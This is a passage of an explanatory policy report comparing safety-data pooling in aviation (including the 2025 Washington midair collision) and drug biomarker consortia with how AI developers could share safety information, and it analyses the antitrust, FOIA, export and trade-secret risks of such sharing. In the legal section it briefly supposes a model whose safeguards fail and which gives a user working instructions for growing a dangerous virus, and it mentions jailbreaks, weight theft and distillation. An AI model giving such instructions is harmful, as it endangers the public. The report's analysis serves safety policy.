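The period since 2007 is the better test of pooling, but there is less evidence. CAST set a goal of a further 50% reduction by 2025, and ASIAS's history includes the goal but no result. Worldwide, the average rate fell by more than a third in the decade to 2025, from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*. That rate covers many airlines outside ASIAS, so a US improvement would not by itself prove that ASIAS was responsible.

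Specific cases, such as the one in Denver, are more convincing because analysts could identify both a hazard and a change that addressed it. They are good evidence that pooling data finds problems before anyone dies, but nobody can reliably estimate from them how many lives it has saved.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, an official helicopter route along the river with a height limit of 200 feet at that point. Even a helicopter that kept to the limit and stayed over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. The aircraft collided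 at about 278 feet.

In the following days and weeks, ASIAS gave the NTSB data on earlier encounters near the airport. The investigators then looked for every other source that might have revealed the danger. The records they found cover different periods and partly overlap.

| Record | Period | Encounters near the airport | Who had access before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar data analyzed by ASIAS | Oct. 2021 to Dec. 2024 | 15,214 between airliners and helicopters less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically; in 85 of them, less than 1,500 feet and 200 feet | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
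| A separate FAA radar analysis of Route 4 and a connecting route | Jan. 2018 to Feb. 2025 | 4,067 within 1,000 feet, of which 348 were within 500 feet | FAA air traffic staff |
| Airline flight recorders (FOQA) | 2021 to 2024 | 78 cockpit commands to climb or descend because of a helicopter | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Pilots' ASAP reports | Feb. 2020 to Oct. 2024 | 85 close calls with helicopters | Airlines and ASIAS |
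| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar. 2013 to Mar. 2024 | 90 close calls with helicopters | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| NASA's reporting system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 close calls with helicopters | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct. 2019 to Feb. 2025 | None | The Army |

The figure of 15,214 is less alarming than it looks because it amounts to 1.6% of the airport's commercial flights in the period. The radar data also do not show whether a helicopter pilot could see the jet and had agreed to stay clear of it, which was normal practice there. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are harder to excuse because the FAA's definition of a near midair collision includes passes closer than 500 feet that create a possibility of collision.

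Some of the written reports described close calls very similar to the accident. One pilot approaching runway 33 had to change course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter. In April 2024, nine months before the collision, another crew told NASA that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below them without any warning from controllers. The crew asked for better separation between helicopters on the river and aircraft coming in to land.

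### Why nobody acted on them

One reason is that a standard measure of collision risk did not work where the danger was greatest. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that alerts the crew to nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, orders a climb or descent. It gives no such orders to a landing aircraft below 900 feet, partly to avoid needless alarms. ASIAS had used these orders to identify some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, but could not detect the same risk close to the runway. The milder alerts continue at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them.

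Pooled data can be falsely reassuring if everyone contributing to it relies on a measure that misses the same risks. Comparing Reagan National with other airports, for example, would have been reassuring, because it had 13.9 orders to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports.

Access was another problem. The NTSB's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that PSA took part in ASIAS and reviewed its own pilots' reports, but could not see the radar data on how close aircraft were coming. The Army did not take part and had no program for analyzing its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know how often its pilots flew above the route's altitude limit. Of 523 helicopter flights on that part of Route 4 over 13 months, 260 exceeded the limit at least once.

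Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision-avoidance system. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which suggests that simply telling operators could have reduced the risk without any advanced analysis.

The FAA's air traffic organization missed the danger even though it had access to most of the data. One of its systems automatically flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff who reviewed them mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, although much of the danger came from flights that the rules allowed. They classified none of the encounters as a near midair collision.

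The FAA also had no standard way to define or track incidents in which aircraft came too close to each other. Price (2026), who led the NTSB's work on safety data, noted in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones. Without an agreed definition, it was hard to compare airports or notice that one was getting worse.

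The controllers in the tower understood the problem best. After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years and, according to Homendy, recalled getting little explanation of why senior managers did not adopt it. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because such markings were for hazards on the ground. More data might have strengthened the controllers' case, but someone with the authority to move the route would still have had to agree.

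In the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the probable cause includes the placement of the route, the FAA's failure to review routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations, and too much reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. The NTSB also lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor.

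Two earlier audits, neither of them about Washington's helicopters, had also criticized how the FAA used the safety data it collected. A 2012 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the program for controllers' voluntary reports was gathering data without using them effectively, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012). HSToday reported that a 2021 audit of ASIAS found that it had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis and that FAA inspectors lacked access to national trends that could have helped them oversee airlines.

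### What the investigators want changed

On March 11, 2025, before issuing its final report, the NTSB called the distance between Route 4 and aircraft landing on runway 33 an intolerable risk and urged the FAA to close that part of the route whenever the runway was in use. Three days later the FAA removed it from the charts altogether. The controllers had been asking for a similar change for more than a decade.

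The final report, which the board adopted in January 2026, contains 50 recommendations. Several concern the use of data:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where they happen.
- It should promptly tell everyone involved in a near midair collision or a collision-avoidance order, while the records are still available.
- The Transportation Department's inspector general should audit how air traffic facilities share data with outside organizations, and publish the results.
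- The Army should start analyzing flight data from its helicopters.

The public database would depart from ASIAS's confidential methods, but it need not discourage airlines from sharing data. The most revealing evidence near Washington came from radar, which the FAA collects without relying on airlines to volunteer it. The agency could publish the location and distance of each encounter without revealing what a pilot had said in confidence. AI has no equivalent independent source, because the company that runs a closed model holds the fullest records of how it behaves in use.

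## How drug makers pool safety data and get biomarkers accepted

Drug makers had to start by improving their measurements. Airlines could go straight to pooling their records because flight recorders measure a steep descent accurately, but drug makers' standard tests for kidney damage gave late and sometimes misleading results. No company acting alone could get a better test accepted.

### Why the old tests lasted so long

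For over a century, doctors have checked the kidneys by measuring two waste products in the blood, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN). Both build up when the kidneys filter less blood. But kidneys have spare capacity, so a drug can do significant damage before either level rises.

An experiment at Merck shows how long the delay can be. *Kidney Injury Molecule-1 Outperforms Traditional Biomarkers of Kidney Injury* (Vaidya, Ozer and colleagues, 2010) describes rats given gentamicin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. After three days on the highest dose, the rats' urine contained 23 times the normal level of the protein kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), but their creatinine was still normal. Creatinine was high by day nine, when kidney tissue was already dying. Creatinine can also rise when the kidneys are healthy. In a Novartis study, a liver poison raised it in rats with no kidney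 damage, apparently because their muscles were breaking down.

Late detection is a particular problem in phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. The volunteers are often healthy and have nothing to gain from the drug. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's 2018 *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary*, researchers often keep doses well below the level that harmed animals' kidneys. This protects the volunteers but may also stop researchers from trying doses high enough to work.

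A company with a better test faced the cost of testing many compounds. It also had a credibility problem, because it would be asking a regulator to trust a test that might make its own drugs look safe. The alternative was to wait for published research to produce a consensus, which the FDA's reviewers considered inefficient and unreliable (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009, *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity*).

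### From a company's laboratory to a regulator's decision

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium offers a faster route. The non-profit Critical Path Institute (C-Path) has run it since 2006, with advice from the US, European and Japanese drug regulators. Its first successful project, on the kidney, went through five steps.

1. Companies brought candidates from their own laboratories. Merck and Novartis had identified and tested the new markers, and they then shared the findings with the other members for further study, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The consortium considered 22 markers and put forward seven. Many of the others did not have enough data behind them.
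2. Several laboratories tested the candidates. Merck, Novartis and the FDA's own scientists gave rats drugs that damage the kidneys, collected urine and blood, and then examined slices of kidney under a microscope. All three measured KIM-1, which academic researchers had discovered.
3. Members agreed on how to analyze the results. They adopted a shared vocabulary for kidney damage and a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (massive), since one pathologist's "slight" might be another's "moderate".
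4. The consortium sent the evidence to the regulators and proposed a use for each marker. The regulators looked for gaps, asked for more data and carried out a full review.
5. The regulators qualified the markers, which means they decided that developers may rely on them for a stated use.

Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any drug developer can use it for the stated purpose without submitting the evidence again, whether or not the developer belongs to the consortium. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, keep most of what they exchange among themselves.

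Companies also had to reveal fairly little for the kidney project. Many of the drugs they gave the rats, such as gentamicin and the cancer drug cisplatin, were well-known kidney poisons, so competitors learned nothing from the results about drugs in development. Later projects required more disclosure. For its work on pancreatic damage, the consortium used results from members' proprietary drug candidates as well as standard poisons, according to the Critical Path Institute.

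### The seven markers for rats

The evidence came from 43 rat studies, most lasting three weeks or less. Merck did 20 of them, Novartis 19 and the FDA four, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009).

The analysts scored each test by its "area under the curve", the chance that a randomly chosen rat with kidney damage has a higher reading than a randomly chosen rat without it. A test no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1. The Novartis studies covered damage to the kidney's filters and to its tubules, which recover useful substances from the filtered fluid.

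| Test | Score for damage to the tubules (135 injured rats, about 600 others) | Score for damage to the filters (41 injured rats, 698 others) |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (old) | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| BUN (old) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| KIM-1 | 0.89 | |
| Clusterin | 0.85 | |
| Total protein | | 0.86 |
| β2-microglobulin | | 0.89 |
| Cystatin C | | 0.90 |

Merck supplied the data on the other two markers, albumin and trefoil factor 3. Albumin did better than both old tests. Trefoil factor 3 did not, but it added information when analysts combined it with those tests.

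The FDA's reviewers questioned these scores. They first disagreed with the consortium about how to count rats that had received a poison and had high marker levels, but whose kidneys looked healthy. The consortium wanted to leave these rats out, arguing that the marker might be detecting damage before it became visible, or that the pathologist, who had looked at only one thin slice of one kidney, might have missed the damage. The reviewers replied that nobody had shown this, and they counted these cases as false alarms. AI developers could easily have the same argument over a test that flags a dangerous capability in a model when human experts find none.

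The reviewers' other main concern was that the pathologists had known which rats received the poison. A pathologist who expects damage is more likely to see it, which would make the markers look more accurate than they were. The FDA suggested that Merck and Novartis swap slides and grade each other's. The consortium instead gave 256 slides to an outside pathologist at SRI International, a research institute. The check was still only partly blind, because the Novartis slides had not been shuffled and the Merck slides had been only partly shuffled.

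In 42% of cases, the outside pathologist and Novartis disagreed about whether a rat was injured. Some of the disagreement may have come from differences in slide quality or how much detail each pathologist recorded. With the outside pathologist's grades, KIM-1's score on these Novartis slides fell from 0.95 to 0.82, while creatinine's fell only from 0.66 to 0.62. KIM-1 was still clearly better than creatinine, but by less than with Novartis's own grades. On the Merck slides, albumin no longer had a clear advantage over the old tests when the FDA's reviewers counted every rat.

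Blank and colleagues found other weaknesses. Only cisplatin and gentamicin had been tested in all three laboratories, and the companies had often used doses so high that the damage was already extensive when they examined it. Strangely, at the highest dose of mercury, which damaged the rats' kidneys most, KIM-1 rose less than creatinine did, possibly because the dying cells could no longer make the protein. A laboratory that relied on KIM-1 alone could therefore underestimate the most serious damage.

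The regulators accepted all seven markers anyway, but for a narrow use. Companies may voluntarily measure them in rat studies, alongside the old tests and microscopic examination of tissue, to detect sudden kidney damage caused by a drug. The FDA did not qualify them as the main way of monitoring people or of deciding when to stop dosing. This seems a reasonable response to good but incomplete evidence, because a marker that only adds to existing checks can do only limited harm if it proves less accurate than the studies suggested.

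The process was quick. The consortium made its first submission in June 2007. The regulators announced their acceptance in 2008 but did not publish their final documents until January 2009. Japan's regulator has also qualified the markers.

### What the 2010 papers added

In May 2010 the journal *Nature Biotechnology* published a series of papers on the work, which let outside scientists examine the evidence. Vaidya and colleagues assessed KIM-1 in 17 rat studies, ten from Novartis, six from Merck and one in which researchers briefly cut off the blood supply to the kidneys. They reported scores of 0.91 to 0.99 for KIM-1, 0.79 to 0.90 for BUN and 0.73 to 0.85 for creatinine.

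These headline figures exclude poisoned rats whose kidneys looked healthy, a method the FDA's reviewers had declined to rely on. Including those rats lowers KIM-1's score in the Novartis studies from 0.91 to 0.88. The paper reports both versions, and KIM-1 scores best in both.

In the Novartis studies, when each test's alarm level was set so that only 5% of healthy rats triggered it, KIM-1 identified 79% of the rats with damaged tubules, compared with 52% for BUN and 44% for creatinine. When the damage was slight, the figures were 71%, 48% and 29%. KIM-1's lead over creatinine was wider for slight damage, when an early warning is most useful, although its lead over BUN was slightly narrower.

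A companion paper, *Urinary clusterin, cystatin C, beta2-microglobulin and total protein* (2010), drew on ten studies and found that clusterin was better than both old tests at detecting damage to the tubules. Another, *Urinary biomarkers trefoil factor 3 and albumin enable early detection* (2010), covered the two markers that Merck had supplied. Scientists had known about both markers for years, but according to the paper, nobody had evaluated them rigorously enough for use in regulated drug development.

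### A panel for human trials

Extending the work to people took another ten years. In rats, researchers can check whether a high reading means damage by killing the animal and examining its kidneys. This is much harder to establish in human volunteers, whose kidneys can't be examined that way.

In October 2014 the FDA issued a "letter of support" for two more markers, osteopontin and NGAL, according to BioCentury's *FDA backs further study of kidney biomarkers* (2014). Such a letter encourages scientists to study a marker but does not qualify it. The consortium then worked with the Biomarkers Consortium, a similar partnership run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The FDA received their full evidence on January 22, 2018, according to its *Biomarker Qualification Determination*. That October, the partners announced the FDA's approval, its first qualification of a safety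 biomarker for use in clinical trials, in C-Path's *FNIH Biomarkers Consortium and Critical Path Institute Achieve the First Ever Qualification* (2018).

The test combines six markers in urine: KIM-1, clusterin, cystatin C, osteopontin, NGAL and an enzyme, NAG. For each volunteer, researchers divide the level of each marker after the drug by the level before it, having adjusted both for how dilute the urine was. This gives six ratios, *r*₁ to *r*₆. The combined score is their geometric mean:

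score = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄ × *r*₅ × *r*₆)^(1/6)

If two markers double, two quadruple and two stay the same, the product is 64 and the score is 2. Researchers then take the geometric mean of the scores for everyone who received the same dose and compare it with a table of values from groups of healthy people who took no drug. A result above the chosen threshold means the group is unlikely to be normal, and the researchers should find out why.

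Averaging makes the score less sensitive to chance changes in one marker, but it can also hide a real change. If one marker rises tenfold and the other five do not change, the score is only about 1.5. The FDA therefore advises researchers to investigate any very high reading in one marker or one person, whatever the group's score.

The human evidence was limited. The normal range came from 76 healthy volunteers at one site, most of them white and overweight. The only other group was 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer, in a study that was not designed to test the panel. Thirteen of them developed signs of kidney injury after cisplatin treatment. The patients' scores were outside the normal range even before treatment, so the FDA restricted the panel's use to healthy volunteers. Nobody had checked the thresholds on a second set of people.

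The permitted use is therefore narrow. Researchers may use the panel in phase 1 trials, together with the standard tests, when they already have reason to think a drug could damage the kidney's tubules. They may use it to assess a group that received a particular dose, but not to monitor an individual patient.

### What has followed since 2018

The FDA qualified no biomarkers between 2018 and November 2025. It then qualified three in two months, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. One was the liver enzyme glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), a safety marker from the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium. Another was bone mineral density, which drug makers can now use to judge osteoporosis treatments.

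GLDH can help detect liver damage in patients with muscle disease. The usual blood test for liver damage measures an enzyme that is also present in muscle, so patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, whose muscles waste away, can have high levels even when their livers are healthy. A drug trial in these patients may therefore raise false alarms about the liver, or doctors may miss real damage because they attribute high levels to the muscle disease. Muscles contain very little GLDH, so a high GLDH level suggests liver damage. C-Path (2025) said that the FDA's decision came more than ten years after the first study.

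The consortium is also working on a kidney panel for a wider group, people with normal kidney function. The FDA took more than two years just to accept the plan for gathering and analyzing the evidence.

| Project | Starting point | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven kidney markers for rats | First submission, June 2007 | Accepted in 2008 | About a year |
| Kidney panel for healthy volunteers | Acceptance of the rat markers, 2008 | Qualified in 2018 | About ten years |
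| GLDH for liver damage | First study | Qualified in November 2025 | More than ten years |
| Kidney panel for a wider group | Plan submitted, September 2022 | Plan accepted in December 2024, with the full evidence still to be submitted | More than two years for the plan alone |

The FDA's final review took about nine months after the full evidence arrived, which is only a small part of the ten years in the table's second row.

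### eTOX and its neutral host

The European project eTOX used studies that companies had already done, whereas the kidney project produced new ones to answer a question. Drug makers rarely publish their animal tests on compounds that never reached the market, but they keep large archives of them. If companies pooled these records, scientists could build software to predict whether a new compound would be toxic. Companies could then avoid some expensive failures and use fewer animals.

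A partnership between the European Union and the drug industry funded the project, which started in January 2010 with a budget of €18.7 million over seven years. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) reports that 13 companies had contributed data from 3,970 study reports by 2014. The shared database covered 1,214 drugs and drug candidates. Seventeen universities, research institutes and small companies also took part.

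Lhasa Limited, a non-profit in Leeds, held the data as an "honest broker". It already had a toxicology database that the project could adapt, and it had run earlier exchanges of confidential data for the industry, according to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*. Companies could put each set of data into one of four classes, so they did not have to share everything with their competitors.

| Class | Who could use the data |
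|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Non-confidential shared | Everyone in the project, but nobody outside it |
| Confidential shared | The owner and Lhasa, plus any model builder who signed a secrecy agreement with the owner |
| In-house | Only the owner, which could use the data to check the project's prediction models |

The two most restricted classes allowed some learning from data that competitors never saw. AI developers could copy the in-house class in particular. A company that won't share records of how people misuse its model could still run a shared detection tool on them and tell the others how well it worked.

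Collecting the data was slow. Each company's lawyers had to approve the reports, and staff then had to extract the results by hand because most of the reports were on paper or scanned. Some companies insisted on approving every report separately, even when they had already shared the structure of the compound, according to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*. Companies had also used different terms for the same organs and injuries, so curators had to match them to a standard list. Without this step, a search for one kind of liver damage would have missed every report that gave it another name.

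By 2014, several companies were using the database to compare new drug candidates with older compounds. Lhasa continued to host the animal data in the successor project, eTRANSAFE. By the midpoint of that project, companies were contributing data much faster than they had to eTOX, according to *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management*. One likely reason is that many newer studies were already in a standard electronic format. Legal barriers to full sharing were still the companies' biggest difficulty.

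### Slow decisions and few biomarkers

The US program has qualified very few biomarkers for its age. *Data Driven Insights the Biomarker Qualification Program Takeaways and Recommendations*, an analysis by the patient advocacy and research group Friends of Cancer Research, counted eight from 2007 to July 2025. Three more were added late in 2025, bringing the total to 11, of which five are for safety. Applicants typically took 31 months to develop a plan for gathering evidence. The FDA then took a median of 14 months to review it, twice its target.

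European regulators handled 77 biomarker procedures between 2008 and 2020 and issued nine formal opinions in favor of a marker's use, according to *Biomarkers in Medicines Development*. Some applicants were asking only for advice, so nine in 77 is not a success rate. Three of the nine opinions concerned trials of a single company's Alzheimer's drug, so the total overstates the benefit to the rest of the industry.

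People who know the US program well see causes of delay besides slow reviewers. Experts quoted in Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* said the program lacked dedicated money and staff with the right mix of skills. A working group convened by Friends of Cancer Research argued in *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* that the process does not fit how evidence about a biomarker builds up over time. The group wants the FDA to set different levels of proof for different levels of risk. Applicants also cause some of the delay. *Identifying and overcoming challenges in the EMA's qualification of novel methodologies*, a review of the European process, found that many applicants did not properly describe or justify their proposed use.

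The three decisions in late 2025 ended a seven-year gap. In April 2026, the trade press article *US FDA Biomarker Qualification Process Improving, But Workload Remains An Issue* (Moser, 2026) reported that the US process was getting better, although the workload was still a problem.

Defenders of the consortia can also argue that a count of qualifications understates their effect. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, an account of another kidney-marker consortium, reports that the consortium's markers became routine in safety testing after regulators qualified them in 2010. C-Path (2026) announced a paper on how companies have used the six-marker kidney panel in trials and how the panel affected their work. Both accounts come from organizations with an interest in showing that the consortia are effective. Still, use in trials is a better measure of success than the number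 of qualified markers, and a few good markers for common problems could justify a lot of work.

Regulators can move faster by issuing letters of support, but this carries risk. In 2016 EMA issued one for a group of liver markers, then withdrew it in 2019 after misconduct at one of the research centers involved, according to *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol*, which blames letters that regulators and consortia had produced too hastily. A full qualification review might not have uncovered the misconduct, but the FDA's slide check in the kidney project shows how much independently checking the raw material can change the results.

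Slow qualification would hurt AI developers more than drug makers. A kidney marker is still useful after ten years of study because kidney biology does not change in that time. AI developers release new models every few months, and a test that detects a dangerous capability in one model may fail on the next. They could use the consortium's methods (shared definitions, testing in several laboratories and blind grading), but they would need to decide whether to qualify a test within weeks or months.

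### The data that companies kept back

Companies in eTOX often withheld the most commercially sensitive details, and 477 of the 1,214 compounds in the shared database appeared without their chemical structure. Another company could see that such a compound had damaged rats' livers, but could not tell whether its own drug candidate was similar. The missing structures made these records much less useful as warnings, and less useful for building software that predicts toxicity from structure.

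Briggs and colleagues explain that a company might protect even a failed compound because it may still be working on related ones, and the structure would show competitors what kind of compound it was pursuing. Information about the failure could therefore be most valuable to others when the company has the most reason to hide it. The same is true of an AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability while working on an unreleased model.

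Still, partial sharing was much better than before, when nobody outside a company could see its reports. The database included many failed compounds, and it gave the structures of 737 compounds. Companies might have contributed far less if the project had required full disclosure.

That is a good argument for flexible access rules, but it does not remove the bias in what companies chose to share. If they withheld the most surprising or worrying results, software trained on the rest would make new compounds look more predictable than they are. Adding thousands more ordinary reports would not correct this. The number of reports companies contributed is also no measure of how many relevant ones they left in their archives.

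## Securing legal protection for sharing

Drug makers withheld chemical structures mainly for commercial reasons. Companies also withhold safety information for legal reasons, which a confidentiality agreement can only partly address.

### Five legal risks in one report

Suppose a developer finds that its model has given a user working instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The developer fixes the problem and sends the other Forum members a report containing the prompts, the model's answers and the reason its safeguards failed. This creates five separate legal risks.

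Someone could make an antitrust claim that the exchange is part of an illegal agreement between competitors. The claim would be about the companies' dealings with one another rather than the fault in the model.

Someone who caught the virus could sue the developer and demand the report as evidence of what the company knew and when. Attorney-client privilege often protects a company's internal legal advice, but a company usually loses that protection for documents it shares with outsiders. A state attorney general could also use the report, for instance to argue that the developer had broken California's SB 53.

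The report could become public if it reaches a government agency. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which doesn't apply to the Forum or its members. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that this includes information a company customarily keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too. A developer can reduce the risk by getting that promise in writing before sharing the report. The incident reports that California's SB 53 requires are exempt from the state's public records law.

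The developer could also lose trade secrets. The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it, and sharing it under a confidentiality agreement usually meets that test. Misuse is harder to prove, because if a competitor learned from the report how the developer's filters worked and used the idea in its own product, the developer might never find out.

Finally, under US export rules, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States, even in conversation, has generally exported it to that person's country. Instructions for growing a virus might include controlled technology, although a note that a safeguard had failed probably would not. Published information is mostly outside these rules, so a confidential report can carry more export risk than a public one. Meserole raised export control alongside antitrust when he asked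 Congress for clarity in June 2026. The rules on hacking tools already make exceptions for people who disclose a software flaw so that someone can fix it, and a similar exception for flaws in AI models would solve much of the problem.

### When an exchange between rivals becomes suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", which means the plaintiff does not have to prove that the agreement harmed competition and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive this test.

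The Supreme Court held in 1978 that exchanging information, even about prices, is not illegal per se. An exchange becomes suspect when it helps competitors predict and match one another's decisions. The danger is greatest when the information concerns current or future plans, identifies a particular company and circulates among a few large sellers.

Under federal antitrust guidance in force until 2023, hospitals could normally exchange price and wage data safely if a third party ran the exchange, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five hospitals, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The combined figures that airlines see through ASIAS have most of these features. A jailbreak report has almost none of them, since it is recent, comes from one company and goes straight to that company's rivals. Its main protection is that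 it describes a safety problem rather than prices or wages.

A jailbreak report describes how an attack works, and each recipient decides what to do about it. Nothing in it helps a company set prices, and customers get a safer product. The sender should still leave out anything about its future products. Felstead notes that access to a competitor's unreleased model could allow a company to infer commercially sensitive information, and a detailed report on such a model might allow the same inference.

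Sharing release dates is riskier. If five developers know that the sixth will not launch its next model until June, they can delay their own launches without fear of losing customers. Developers rarely need a competitor's release date to defend against an attack. When timing matters, the developer sharing the information can often tell the others how soon they need a safeguard without revealing its launch plans.

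An agreement to slow down is riskier still because it restricts output. Safety is also a weak defense. In another case from 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The companies could not count on a court applying the rule of reason to an AI agreement, though it might do so because judges have little experience with such arrangements.

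A warning can become part of a slowdown if the recipient has promised to stop work when it arrives. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, *Coordinated pausing* (2023), in which developers pause when tests reveal a dangerous capability in any company's model. The antitrust risk depends on how they arrange this:

- If each developer decides independently to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement.
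- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable.
- If each makes the same promise to a shared auditor, the effect may be much the same, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

The Forum has not described any such promise, so its members can defend the exchange as a source of information that leaves each company free to make its own decisions.

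### What protection is available now

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. The existing options for legal protection differ mainly in who can still sue.

| Protection | What it gives the companies | Who can still bring an antitrust case |
|---|---|---|
| Private rules and legal advice | Fewer mistakes, and a record of a lawful purpose | Anyone |
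| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department now intends to sue | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states, private plaintiffs, and the department if it changes its mind |
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and actual instead of triple damages | Anyone, but usually for less money |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanges about cyber threats, while the act is in force | Nobody, if the exchange qualifies |
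| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defense for carrying out a voluntary agreement made with the government | Anyone, but the companies can use the defense |

The Forum already relies on private rules. Its list of permitted uses, for example, is evidence that members share information for safety. Members can also keep sales staff out of the channel and have a lawyer check each report. These precautions make a violation less likely, but they cannot prevent a lawsuit.

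To get a business review letter, the Forum would describe its exchange to the Justice Department. The department would then say whether it intended to sue, or decline to say. Felstead suggests that fear of the department declining may explain why AI developers have not asked for a letter. In 2000, the department set an encouraging precedent when it told the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies, that it did not intend to challenge a planned exchange of cybersecurity information. The department normally publishes both the request and its answer, so the Forum would have to reveal more about its agreement. This may put members off, but it would help everyone else judge the agreement.

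Congress passed the first version of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 because companies feared that joint research would lead to antitrust suits. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their joint activity owe a successful plaintiff only the actual losses from that activity, instead of the usual three times that amount. If they win, they may also recover their legal fees.

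Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on red-teaming methods and shared technical benchmarks. It might not cover a warning about a particular group of hackers, which isn't obviously research. The act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it probably wouldn't cover a coordinated pause. Protection also depends on a contract, so the Forum's signed agreement is a better basis for protection than informal calls between researchers.

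The 2015 cybersecurity act protects the kind of sharing closest to the Forum's. It lets private companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. It does not permit price fixing, market division or exchanges about future competitive plans.

Whether the act covers information shared through the Forum depends on the subject. It clearly covers information about an attempt to steal a model's weights, and probably covers a jailbreak that makes an AI agent attack a computer network. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a virus is harder to include, because the main danger is not to a computer system. Evidence that a new model is unusually good at virology almost certainly doesn't qualify. Adversarial distillation is also a difficult case, since the act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms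 of service. Distillation through stolen accounts would be easier to include than distillation through ordinary paid accounts.

The act also reduces some of the other risks. Threat information that a company gives the federal government under the act's rules is exempt from FOIA, and agencies generally may not use it to regulate the company's lawful activities. Nobody may sue a company for sharing information in line with those rules, but a customer who lost data in an attack can still sue over the security failure.

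Companies cannot be sure the act will remain in force. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress then revived it through temporary extensions, one of which ran to September 30, 2026. A company that wants to rely on the act after that date must first confirm that Congress has renewed it. Information shared while the act was in force keeps its protection.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires the most government involvement. The president can approve voluntary agreements that help with national defense, and companies then have a defense against antitrust claims over actions they take under those agreements. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Section 708 might even cover a coordinated pause, but only if the administration wanted one.

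### The missing federal guidance

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Meserole was still asking for guidance on security information in June 2026, and antitrust experts were calling for guidance on AI that November. This suggests that the agencies have not replaced them with guidance for AI developers.

Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough. Their "safety zones" covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, or joint research that had at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that leading AI developers would qualify. The guidelines' general explanation of the rule of reason would still be useful, particularly if the agencies added examples about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

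A better model is the 2014 joint statement in which the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies could say the same about AI without waiting for Congress. However, guidance does not prevent private lawsuits, and a later administration can withdraw it.

### Felstead's proposed exemption

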